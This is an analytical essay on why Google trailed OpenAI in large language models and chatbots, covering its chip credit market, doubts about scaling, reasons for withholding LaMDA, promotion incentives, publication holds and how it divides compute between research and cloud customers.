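The replacement effect is a plausible reason for Google's late start, but a weak one for the three years it then took to reach first place. Until November 2022, Google could reasonably hope that search would go on as before if it held its chatbot back. Once OpenAI had released ChatGPT, waiting did much less to protect search, because people who preferred a chatbot could already use one.

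## Why did Google invent the transformer but not release ChatGPT first?

Google missed two opportunities between the transformer paper in 2017 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It did not train a very large language model before OpenAI did so with GPT-3 in 2020, and it did not release the chatbots it had built. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin admitted both in a December 2025 talk, published as Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures*. He said Google "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute" after the transformer paper and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

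Failing to train a chatbot and failing to release one may well have different causes, though people often treat them as one mistake. A company that wants to protect its search business has a reason to keep a chatbot from the public, but much less reason not to train one in private.

### How Google Brain shared out its chips

The best-known explanation for why Google did not build a model like GPT-3 first comes from David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI during the early work on GPT-3 and then led Google's work on large language models for about a year. In the Latent Space podcast episode *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, Luan recalled waking up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, because he assumed Google would get there first. Google had more chips and employed the people who had invented the underlying methods. One of them, Noam Shazeer, had already given a talk about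 wanting a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

At Google, he found that the reason was how Google Brain divided its chips. Each researcher received credits to spend on chip time in an internal market, the Brain Credit Marketplace. Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, who have also left Google, described the same system in a Bloomberg report that Advisor Perspectives republished in May 2026. The price of a chip rose and fell with demand.

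Such a market suits small projects. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has 400 researchers and 4,000 chips, and gives each researcher 100 credits a month. If everybody spends all their credits, a chip costs 10 credits a month and each researcher gets ten chips, enough for an experiment on a small model. Someone who wants 1,000 chips for three months needs 10,000 credits each month, the whole allowance of 100 people. The floating price doesn't help, because as long as everybody spends their credits, a quarter of the chips will always cost a quarter of the credits.

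Those 100 people would have to stop their own research, and most would have little reason to. Suppose a month of a researcher's own work is worth 1, both to the company and to the researcher's career, and the large run takes three months of each person's time. The company then gives up work worth 300. If the run has a one-in-five chance of producing something worth 3,000, its expected value is 600, so the company should go ahead. But the few people leading the run would get most of the recognition. If a place far down the author list is worth 5 to a contributor, a one-in-five chance of it is worth only 1, and the contributor gives up 3 for it. Each contributor does better by refusing, even though the company loses as a result. A manager who controlled all 4,000 chips could simply assign 1,000 of them to the run.

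Luan estimated that running a giant job meant persuading 19 or 20 colleagues not to do any work. He thought Google should have given Shazeer half of all its TPUs, and that if it had, "they would have destroyed us". Goldie said that some researchers got around the problem by pooling their credits and using those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. That can make an overnight experiment possible, but it is a poor way to supply a run that needs a large share of the chips for weeks.

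This is organisational friction, and it is more structural than cultural because Brain's leaders could have changed the rule quickly, although the expectation behind the rule was cultural. Luan described 2012 to 2017 as a time when "you and your three best friends" could change the world with a research paper, and said that Google was still organised that way. The transformer came out of that period. Letting everyone choose their own project works well when a useful experiment fits on a few chips and nobody knows which idea will succeed, but it works badly once the most useful experiment needs a large part of the lab's chips.

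Luan, Dai and Goldie all left Google to found AI companies. Founders have to raise money and recruit staff, often from Google, so they benefit if people believe that large firms waste their chips. Luan also saw the market from inside only after working on GPT-3, and he judged it knowing that GPT-3 had succeeded. Nobody interviews the researchers whose bad ideas the market rightly denied chips. But the three accounts broadly agree on how the market worked, and Brin, who sits on the board of Google's parent company Alphabet, concedes that Google underinvested. It remains uncertain whether the market caused the underinvestment.

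### The bet on scale

Brain's leaders could have set the market aside for a project they believed in, but they may not have believed in scaling up simple networks. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3 by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that some of OpenAI's leading researchers believed in the scaling hypothesis, while Google Brain and DeepMind did not, or not to the same degree. The hypothesis is that a simple network will develop more and more sophisticated abilities if it gets enough data and compute, without any new design.

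OpenAI's evidence was a regularity in how language models improve. Write *L* for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and *C* for the compute used in training. Gwern gives the curve as

*L* = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048),

where *C* is in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second, kept up for a day. GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of about 1.73. Under this formula, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 10%. Nobody could say in advance what a 10% lower loss would allow a model to do, or be sure that the curve would continue. Spending ten times as much for that reward required conviction.

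Gwern thought Google Brain was too practical and short-term to bet on scaling. DeepMind had a long-term goal, but it expected to reach it by inventing the right algorithms one at a time, roughly like rebuilding a brain module by module. It saw large amounts of compute as a tool for finding those algorithms. OpenAI had no rich owner to fund decades of work, so it bet on scaling, an idea that most of the field disliked.

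Cost can't have been the obstacle. Gwern put the price of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, which was trivial for Google. Google's owners and managers had also already allowed one project to use a comparable amount of compute. Gwern cites an estimate that AlphaGo Zero, the system DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, which is about half of what GPT-3 used.

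DeepMind also provides a rough test of Luan's explanation, because it had a more top-down structure and was not part of Brain's credit market. If the market had been the main obstacle, DeepMind should have been able to train a model like GPT-3 first, but it didn't. Both labs had Google's money and chips, and most of their leaders seem to have thought that bigger text models were not the best use of them. The comparison is imperfect, because DeepMind had its own research tradition and less reason than Brain to care about language. But it suggests that a lack of conviction about bigger text models mattered more than the credit market.

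Doubt was also more reasonable in 2020 than it looks now. Gwern, who became one of the best-known advocates of scaling, admitted expecting the gains to fade before models reached GPT-3's size, as the results of several earlier models, including Google's own, had seemed to suggest. OpenAI was not certain at first either. Luan said that its researchers believed in scale but that the direction became clear only when results came in. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave them a good reason to try a model 117 times as large.

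Some senior people at Google believed in larger models. Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a 2026 interview with Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, who led its AI division for much of the preceding fifteen years, summarises his view over that period as "bigger model, more data, better results". Shazeer told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *25 years at Google* (2025), that predicting the next word had seemed to him the best problem in the world, because a system that did it really well could do almost anything. In 2020 Shazeer wrote an internal memo, "MEENA Eats The World", predicting that language models would take up most of the world's computing. *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) reports that key decision-makers mostly ignored the memo or even laughed at it.

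Neither Dean nor Shazeer turned this belief into a model of GPT-3's size before OpenAI did. Shazeer had no authority over the chips, and under the credit market he would have had to persuade his colleagues one by one. Dean had authority and used it to back neural networks and the TPU years before they were fashionable, but he did not put a large share of Brain's chips behind one text model. Google's lack of conviction and its friction therefore made each other worse. A sceptical company with a strong central budget might have changed course as soon as one executive changed their mind, but at Brain many people had to be persuaded.

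Google's reluctance to release chatbots probably also gave it less reason to train a very large language model, since a company has less to gain from training one if it doesn't plan to sell access to it. OpenAI had a stronger reason because it badly needed something to sell.

### Google did train large models

Google's research kept advancing, as the sizes of its models show. The table includes OpenAI's GPT-3 for comparison. A dense model uses all its parameters to process each word, while a sparse model uses only a small share of them and can therefore have far more parameters for the same compute.

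| Date | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Google's T5 | 11 billion, dense |
| January 2020 | Google's Meena | 2.6 billion, dense |
| May 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3 | 175 billion, dense |
| January 2021 | Google's Switch Transformer | 1.6 trillion, sparse |
| May 2021 | Google's LaMDA | 137 billion, dense |
| December 2021 | DeepMind's Gopher | 280 billion, dense |
| April 2022 | Google's PaLM | 540 billion, dense |

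Google's research groups produced T5 and the Switch Transformer while Brain's researchers were trading credits, so the market cannot have ruled out ambitious projects. The Switch Transformer even passed the trillion parameters that Shazeer, one of its authors, had wanted. But it used only a small part of its network for each word, so it needed less computation than a model of the same size that used all of it. Gwern suspected that Brain worked on GShard, an earlier sparse model, mainly because it might be useful in Google Translate.

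Google's dense models were smaller and later than OpenAI's until OpenAI had shown that scaling worked, which fits a lack of conviction about scaling. Gopher, the first dense model from either of Google's labs to be larger than GPT-3, came 19 months after it. PaLM, three times the size of GPT-3, followed four months later, in the spring of 2022. A firm held back mainly by friction would have had trouble moving that fast unless it had also removed the friction.

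DeepMind then corrected a mistake in how AI labs, including OpenAI, had been sizing models. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, so a lab with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. OpenAI's early work had favoured larger models. In March 2022, after training more than 400 models of different sizes, DeepMind reported that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two. Under DeepMind's rule, OpenAI should have used GPT-3's compute to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

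DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much text. The two used roughly the same compute, and Chinchilla did better on most tasks. Other labs soon changed how they trained their models. So when OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later, Google knew at least as much as OpenAI about how to build large models, and may well have known more, but it lacked a product that the public could use.

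### Chatbots that stayed inside the company

Google had been working on a chatbot for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started building one as a side project around 2018, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Fox Business. Google described the chatbot, Meena, in a research paper in 2020. The team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, Meena's product manager until 2020, said Google's leadership refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

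Shazeer joined the project, and the team gave the chatbot more data and compute and renamed it LaMDA. De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to let outside researchers use it, then tried to build it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month, and later asked for a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly refused. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented LaMDA at the company's developers' conference, but only in two recorded conversations where it spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

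De Freitas and Shazeer left later that year to found a chatbot company, Character. Pichai had personally asked them to stay but had not promised a release. According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, Google considered releasing a version of it in May 2022 but decided against it when his views caused controversy inside the company. In August 2022 Google let selected users try a few narrow LaMDA demonstrations in an app called AI Test Kitchen. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public three months later.

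### The reasons for holding back

Google's leaders mostly explained the delay by the risk of errors. In December 2022, staff asked at a company meeting whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity. Dean replied that Google had much more "reputational risk" and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Pichai added that people must be able to trust Google's answers. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search, later gave "factuality and toxicity" as the reasons in sworn testimony.

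Releasing a chatbot posed a real risk to a company's reputation because language models invent facts. Both Google's and Microsoft's first public previews in February 2023 contained errors. The risk was greater for Google than for OpenAI, which had no search business to damage. If a chatbot with Google's name on it gives false answers, people may trust Google's search results less. Google's worry about its reputation was therefore largely a rational reason to delay, even though its leaders presented it as a matter of responsibility.

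A more direct explanation is the threat to search advertising. The US Justice Department argued in its antitrust case that Google was well ahead in generative AI but held the technology back for fear of losing its search monopoly. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, said much the same in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a 2023 press article: "they weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams and business models". Current and former employees told the Journal that executives worried about Google's reputation and its advertising.

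The Justice Department and Suleyman both had an interest in making this charge. The department had to show that Google's conduct had harmed consumers, and delayed technology was one way to do so. Suleyman had left Google and was running a rival AI company. Google's executives had at least as strong a reason to deny the charge, since admitting it could have helped the government win. Google's use of its language models is better evidence. Google had used machine learning in search since 2015, and Dean told staff that language models had so far worked "under the covers" of its products. The company was quick to use the technology to improve search but slow to use it in ways that might replace search, as we would expect if it was protecting its profits.

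The blindness that Henderson and Clark described could also explain this pattern. If Google's managers saw a language model as a new part for the search engine, they would have put it there without asking whether it could be a product by itself. De Freitas and Shazeer did ask, and told colleagues that chatbots would change how people searched. Google's leaders therefore heard the idea, but they may not have believed it. Even in autumn 2023, Raghavan testified that people had come to expect language models to do magic and that "the magic isn't quite there yet". He sounds unconvinced by the product, though the statement also suited Google's case in court.

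Cost probably mattered less. A written answer cost far more to produce than a page of links, according to Neuron Makers, a website without a named author, and the links carried the advertisements. Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, said during Brin's talk that Google handles 10 million searches a minute. At that rate, an extra cent per search would cost about $53 billion a year, against Alphabet's total revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. That is a good reason not to put a chatbot's answer above every search result, but it doesn't justify refusing a small demonstration, since Google could have limited the number of users. Dean and Pichai did not mention cost in the explanations they gave staff.

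Friction best explains the refusals that had little to do with search. Google refused a trial for a few hundred outside researchers, although it would hardly have reduced advertising revenue and the researchers would have expected mistakes. A company spokesman said that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that Google had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years. Such a process can easily stop a project without anyone weighing the possible harm from delay, because reviewers are blamed for approving a chatbot that then insults somebody but usually not for blocking a good one.

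Past controversies had also made Google cautious. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users provoked it into praising Hitler, and some Google employees feared a repeat. In 2018 Google dropped a military contract after staff protested, and Pichai published seven principles for its AI work. Two years later the company had a public dispute with Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, which it denied. By 2022 Google's managers had seen AI cause public trouble several times, but had never seen holding it back do so. In 2024 Brin called Google "too timid to deploy" its language models, according to Benzinga's *Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin Admits Company Was 'Too Timid'*, and he was probably describing this caution. Because it was shared, it is closer to culture in the strict sense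 than any other reason for the delay.

### The "code red"

ChatGPT's success reportedly led Google to declare a "code red", and executives told teams to put generative AI into all of its major products. Fortune (2023) reported on 1 February that Google had asked one AI team, in an internal memo, to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". Five days later Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. Fortune (2023) called the move a response to a disruptive threat. Google opened Bard to the public in March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

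The Justice Department took this speed as proof that Google had been holding back. The speed does show that Google had most of the technology ready, and the sudden hurry is consistent with a rational decision to delay until then. Microsoft, which had little to lose in search, was about to put OpenAI's technology into Bing. In the pre-emption model, the probability that a rival would launch had therefore risen to one.

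However, concern about reputation would have produced the same burst of speed. Millions of people were using ChatGPT despite its mistakes, so it was less embarrassing to release a chatbot that sometimes got things wrong. Pichai said in October 2025 that he had been excited when ChatGPT came out "because I knew the window had shifted", according to NDTV. Google told the Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Lack of conviction could also explain the speed, since ChatGPT had just shown that people wanted a chatbot.

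Pichai also said that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later anyway. Some evidence supports this. Google had been showing search products with generative AI internally since early 2022, and Pichai told staff that December that it had "a lot" planned for 2023. But Meena's team had first asked for a release in 2020, and a launch had also seemed possible in May 2022. Google had been close to launching for more than two years, so it may well have been waiting for another company to go first.

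Because of the delay, Google also lost some of the people it needed. Explaining his departure, Shazeer said he and De Freitas had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". He returned to Google in 2024, and by early 2025 he was one of Gemini's three leaders.

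## How do promotion rules and performance measures steer AI research?

Shazeer left Google again in 2026, this time for OpenAI. In a July Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, Parmy Olson linked such departures to Google's weakness in coding tools, which the column blamed largely on how Google promotes people. According to Olson, Google's managers get ahead by launching a product and then moving to another team, so too few people stay to improve it. Economists have studied such rewards since the early 1990s, and their models help show when the problem would matter for AI research.

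### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. In one of their examples, teachers paid for their pupils' test scores will probably spend more time on what the tests cover and less on curiosity or clear writing. In 1989 one teacher in South Carolina went further and gave pupils the test answers.

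An engineer who divides the week between launching a coding tool and improving the AI model behind it is in a similar position. The company can see a launch, but it can't easily tell who improved the model, because hundreds of people worked on it. Suppose the engineer gets a salary plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured launch work. The engineer likes the job enough to do a normal week without a bonus, but effort on one task makes the other more tiring. The best bonus for the company is then

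α = (B₁ − *k*B₂) / (1 + *r*σ²*m*).

B₁ is the value to the company of an extra hour of launch work, B₂ is the value of an extra hour on the model, and *k* is the number of hours of model work the engineer drops for each extra hour of launch work. In the denominator, *r* is the engineer's dislike of risk, σ² is the amount of luck in the measured result, and *m* is how quickly launch work becomes a burden as the hours rise. The bonus should be weaker when luck has a larger effect on the measured result.

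Suppose an extra hour of work is worth $100 if spent on launches and $150 if spent on the model. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores luck. If the two tasks didn't compete, the company should pay a bonus of $100 for each extra hour of launch work. If each of those hours takes half an hour away from the model, the company loses $75 of model work, so the best bonus is only $25. If it takes 48 minutes, the loss is $120 and the best bonus is minus $20, so the company should discourage launch work even though it has some value.

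Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that a flat salary is the best contract when an hour of measured work is as tiring as an hour of unmeasured work and the product is worthless unless somebody does the unmeasured work. Under those conditions, even a small bonus draws all the worker's effort to the measured task. An employer can also give measurable and unmeasurable work to different people and pay a bonus only for the measurable work.

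Another remedy is ownership. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of restaurants owned by the chain usually get no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees own the restaurant's future profits, so they have a reason to look after the restaurant as well as to sell. The founder of an AI company is in a similar position. Shares give a weaker incentive to one engineer among thousands, because each person's work hardly affects the share price.

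### Pay for risky research

Researchers often have to choose between a method that works fairly well and one that may be useless. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) built a two-period model of how pay affects that choice.

Take, for illustration, a standard method that succeeds half the time and a new one that is equally likely to be worthless or to succeed 80% of the time. A researcher who tries the new method has a 40% chance of success in the first year. After a success, the researcher keeps using it, and after a failure goes back to the standard one. The expected number of successes over two years is

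0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02,

compared with 1.00 for using the standard method twice. The firm should therefore want the researcher to try the new method.

If the firm pays for each success but dismisses anyone who fails in the first year, the researcher can expect 0.72 paid successes from starting with the new method and 0.75 from the standard one, so the standard method is the safer career choice. If the firm keeps everybody and pays only for success in the second year, the figures are 0.62 and 0.50, and the new method is clearly better. Manso shows more generally that a firm that wants exploration should tolerate or even reward early failure, and pay well for later success. Ordinary performance pay is fine if a firm only wants people to repeat what already works.

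Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested this by randomly assigning pay schemes to 379 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price, colour and recipe. A letter from the previous manager recommended a strategy for the business district and said that the manager had never tried another location. The best location was beside the school, but lemonade sold well there only with a quite different recipe and price than the letter recommended.

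| Pay scheme | Share who ended at the best location |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten rounds only | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten rounds if profits are low | 45% |
| The same threat, with a payment if the game ends early | 65% |

People who received a share of all profits mostly adjusted the old recipe. Those on a fixed wage explored more, but less carefully. Only 55% of them kept a full record of their choices and profits, against 82% of those who earned a share of late profits only. The difference between the fixed wage and ordinary profit-sharing could be chance (p = 0.09), but the advantage of late rewards over both is much clearer. So strong incentives can help research if they come late enough, which we would not expect from the multitask model. However, Ederer and Manso designed the game so that the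 old strategy was not the best one. If a firm's current method is already the best, the same pay scheme would mostly lead to wasted experiments.

Working scientists seem to respond in a similar way. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding US biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds a scientist rather than a project, typically for five years at a time. Its first review is lenient, and it gives anyone it drops two more years of funding. The usual grant from the National Institutes of Health pays for a specified project over three to five years, and a scientist whose project fails has trouble renewing it.

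Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. They drew the comparison group from 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields, giving more weight to those whose records resembled the HHMI scientists'. HHMI's scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%. They also produced 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than anything they had published before their appointment. If HHMI had simply picked better scientists, we would expect more hits but not more flops, so the results suggest that its scientists took bigger risks. But HHMI also provides generous research budgets, which may account for some of the difference.

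### What Google rewards

Google introduced its current review system, Googler Reviews and Development (GRAD), in May 2022. Google tells job applicants that staff and managers agree on expectations and check in during the year, with ratings once a year and promotions twice a year. Krouse and Efrati reported in The Information that the old system had formal reviews twice a year and that only 53% of staff thought it was "time well spent". Jackson (2025) reports in *Google to Cut Bonuses for Underperforming Staff Under New Rewards Framework* that the five new ratings are degrees of impact, starting with "Not Enough Impact".

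Google's description does not mention launches or any other specific output, so a year spent making Gemini better at coding could count as impact if somebody recognises it. Under GRAD, the manager writes the promotion file and a committee then discusses it, according to the careers site Taro. Committee members who don't know the work may well find a launch easier to judge than one person's contribution to improving a large model. Google also planned fewer promotions to senior levels than when it was growing quickly, according to a company email quoted in a CNBC report on NECN.

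The claim that launches matter most for promotion is less well documented. Olson calls a launch the "crown jewel" of a promotion packet but cites no Google document or named employee. Olson also quotes a former product director of Jules, one of Google's coding tools, who left for OpenAI and described "a systems problem" in which "different teams have different incentives". This is first-hand evidence of conflicting incentives, but the quoted words don't mention promotion.

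Jonathan Bellack, who joined Google when it bought the advertising company DoubleClick in 2008, gives another first-hand account in *Summer field trip 2.3* (2026). He learned that other teams would ignore a proposal that didn't fit their own plans. People joked that Google was a collection of loosely connected start-ups. Bellack found that the teams' independence made it hard to influence other teams but gave people a lot of freedom in their own area. His account describes advertising at Google long before Gemini, so it is better evidence of an old habit than of current promotion rules.

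Pay and promotion are only part of what AI researchers want from an employer, and some may care more about access to chips.

### Overlapping coding tools

Olson's main example is Google's AI coding tools. Gemini Code Assist suggests code while a programmer types, Jules works on programming tasks in the background, Firebase Studio is for building apps in a web browser, and Antigravity is an editor in which the programmer supervises AI agents. Antigravity came out of a $2.4 billion deal with the start-up Windsurf in 2025. Anthropic, by contrast, built its first big developer conferences around a single coding product, Claude Code.

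Promoting people for launches would produce this kind of overlap, because a manager gets more credit for a new tool than for improving another team's. But Google could also have had good reasons to try several tools. Nobody knew in 2024 whether programmers would prefer suggestions, background agents or a new kind of editor, and Google could afford to test all of them.

If Google was experimenting deliberately, we would expect it to keep the best tool and move people to it. Google has said it is bringing its coding work together under Antigravity. Its new service for running customers' AI agents also uses Antigravity's software, according to 凤凰网科技's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), a Chinese technology report. This is some evidence for the experimental explanation, although the Jules director's remarks suggest that the teams were working towards different goals before then.

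The promotion argument also explains why Google had several coding tools better than it explains why Gemini was weak at coding. Having too many products could make a model worse at programming only indirectly, by spreading programmers over several tools so that each team gets less feedback, and Olson offers no evidence that this happened. In August Fortune (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the company's failure to make coding a priority, a mistake leaders can make under any promotion system.

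### The hold on publication

A published paper makes a researcher's work visible to other labs, which can read it, cite it and offer its author a job. Those labs may never hear who improved part of Gemini. A research lab that wants people to work on its main model therefore faces the multitask problem even if it pays no bonuses.

DeepMind has made publishing harder. The Financial Times reported this in spring 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). A passage from that report in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and says researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Olson describes the rule as a six-month wait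 to see whether the research could be useful for Gemini. According to a summary by the blogger Joshua Berkowitz, DeepMind responded that telling researchers early what they can publish saves them wasted effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Only staff accounts describe the exact rule, but DeepMind defended the changes and did not deny them.

The six-month hold on publishing may partly be a remedy, though Olson presents it as another source of frustration. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer can get more work on an unmeasured task by reducing the reward for a measured one. Delaying publication makes work on Gemini relatively more attractive. It also makes it harder for rivals to use Google's discoveries the way OpenAI used the transformer.

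The hold probably has drawbacks too. Researchers who care about their reputation may leave, and outside readers can't point out mistakes or suggest improvements until the paper appears. In Manso's model, timely feedback is essential for exploration. Google has also moved scientists to other work. Most of the researchers who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, changed jobs within the company in the year to July 2026, according to a Financial Times analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. If such moves are common, Google may be trading some exploration for faster progress on its current products.

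### Benchmark scores as targets

AI benchmarks can distort a lab's work as standardised tests can distort teaching. A lab that trains its model for a benchmark's tasks may raise the score without improving the model as much for other work.

It is reasonable to suspect that Google chased benchmark scores with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but there is little direct evidence that it did. The model led the Intelligence Index in February but did badly on a later, harder command-line test. Chasing scores could produce that pattern, but so could training the model for skills that seemed important at the time, if the tests then moved on to longer tasks. Google's description of GRAD does not mention benchmarks, and neither the former Jules director nor Bellack says that managers set scores as targets.

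Other labs have the same temptation, because OpenAI and Anthropic also publish benchmark results when they release models, and customers and investors compare them on the same rankings. The independent labs also launch quickly; Anthropic released three leading models in the summer of 2026. Pressure to score well and release quickly may therefore distort work across the industry. It could explain why Google fell behind only if it were stronger at Google or did more damage there, and nobody has published evidence of either.

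### Did Google's rules change when its ranking did?

If Google rewarded launches throughout the period, that alone can't explain why it ranked first in November 2025, eleventh in August 2026 and first again in October. Google's review rules changed during these years, but mostly in ways that should discourage risky research.

TechRadar's *Google is overhauling its employee performance systems* reports that under GRAD, executives expected up to 6% of staff to receive low ratings, up from 2%, and the share in the top two categories to fall from 27% to 22%. Fortune (2022) reported in November that staff feared layoffs and that leaders had not ruled them out. A Google researcher therefore had more reason to avoid a project that might produce no results for a year. By Manso's reasoning, this should have reduced exploration, but Google led the index for the first time three years later.

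Google then told employees in April 2025 that more of them could receive the "Outstanding Impact" rating, and that slightly smaller bonuses and share awards for people with middling ratings would help to pay for better rewards at the top. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that these changes would take effect in 2026, so the earlier reward rules applied during both the slump and the recovery. The hold on publishing was also in place at least seven months before Google's first lead. According to The AI Report's *Google Integrates AI Usage into Employee Performance Reviews Across All Departments*, managers began telling staff early in 2026 that their use of AI tools would count in reviews. That rule may encourage people to use the tools, but it could also lead them to do so just for show.

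In August 2026 Google changed the leadership of DeepMind. The messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis, published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, explain who will run what but do not mention ratings, promotion or pay. Google may have changed those rules without announcing it. But Olson predicted in July that fixing the company's management problems would take time, and Google was back in first place by late October.

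Google recovered without any obvious cut in product launches. Dias counts two small Gemini models and new speech, video, music and robotics models between July and late September, while customers were still waiting for Gemini 3.5 Pro. In the weeks around the release of Gemini 4 Carbon, Google also launched a decision-making model, more speech tools and a generator of interactive virtual worlds, according to 凤凰网科技.

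Manso's theory is consistent with this record if catching up required little exploration. By 2023 all the leading labs knew that large language models worked and roughly how to build them. Ordinary performance pay may be good enough for improving a known method. Stricter reviews would then cause harm later, by making another invention like the transformer less likely, and the index would not show that for years.

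A better reply from defenders of the promotion argument is that the same habit can start to matter when the work changes. Rewarding launches might do little harm while labs compete mainly by training a better general model, but much more once customers want a coding agent that a team has improved for years. This would help explain why Google struggled with coding tools in particular. It doesn't explain the recovery in October unless Google found a way around its promotion rules, perhaps by having leaders assign people directly to the most important work.

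A large company can also reward visible output and still compete at the frontier. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was introducing a review system that put more weight on output than on effort, with the largest bonuses for its top performers. By July, Meta was ahead of Google on the Intelligence Index.

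## How does Google divide its computing power between research and customers?

At Google Brain, researchers competed for chips mainly with one another, through the credit market that David Luan blamed for Google's failure to build a GPT-3. Google's researchers now compete with paying customers too. "Inside Google, every TPU has three suitors," the AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Bloomberg in a May 2026 report. Google Cloud wants TPUs to rent or sell to other companies. Search, YouTube and the Gemini app need them to serve their users, and Google DeepMind needs them to train models and test new ideas. Some accounts of Google's slump in 2026 say that DeepMind got too few.

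### How Google says it decides

On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, an analyst asked Pichai how Google chooses between internal projects and outside customers when chips are short. Pichai replied that Google starts with the compute DeepMind needs to train frontier models, "because it's a foundation for everything we do", and then makes long-range plans for search, YouTube and Cloud. He added that Cloud's revenue would have been higher that quarter if Google had been able to meet demand.

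Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, described how Google divides its computing power at an investor conference in March, according to a transcript from Alphabet (2026). Google adds up the demand from its own units and its customers, and estimates the return it can expect from the chips in each use. Some returns are near and fairly certain, while others are distant, as those from Waymo's self-driving cars were five or ten years ago. Google checks the results often and can move chips between uses.

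Pichai went further in a podcast interview in October, saying that DeepMind's frontier research gets top priority for compute and that Google is "forgoing short-term revenues" in Cloud as a result, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a Chinese report on the same interview, adds that Pichai called this priority non-negotiable. But Pichai did not say how much revenue Google was giving up or how much compute research received, so outsiders can't check the claim.

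Google does disclose Cloud's share. Pichai said in April that "just over half" of the company's machine-learning compute in 2026 would go to Cloud, according to MarketBeat. DeepMind therefore shares the remainder with search, YouTube, the Gemini app and Waymo, and probably gets well under half of the total. Cloud also sells Gemini to businesses and presumably needs some of its chips to run it, so not all of Cloud's half goes to rivals.

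Alphabet's spending on buildings and equipment rose from $31 billion in 2022 to $91 billion in 2025. The company expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). About 60% of the planned 2026 spending is for servers, which include the chips, and the rest is for data centres and networking (S&P Global, 2026).

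| Quarter of 2026 | Capital spending | Cloud revenue | Cloud growth on a year earlier | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $35.7 billion | $20.0 billion | 63% | $10.1 billion |
| Second | $44.9 billion | $24.8 billion | 82% | −$5.9 billion |
| Third | $51.4 billion | $30.7 billion | 103% | −$9.1 billion |

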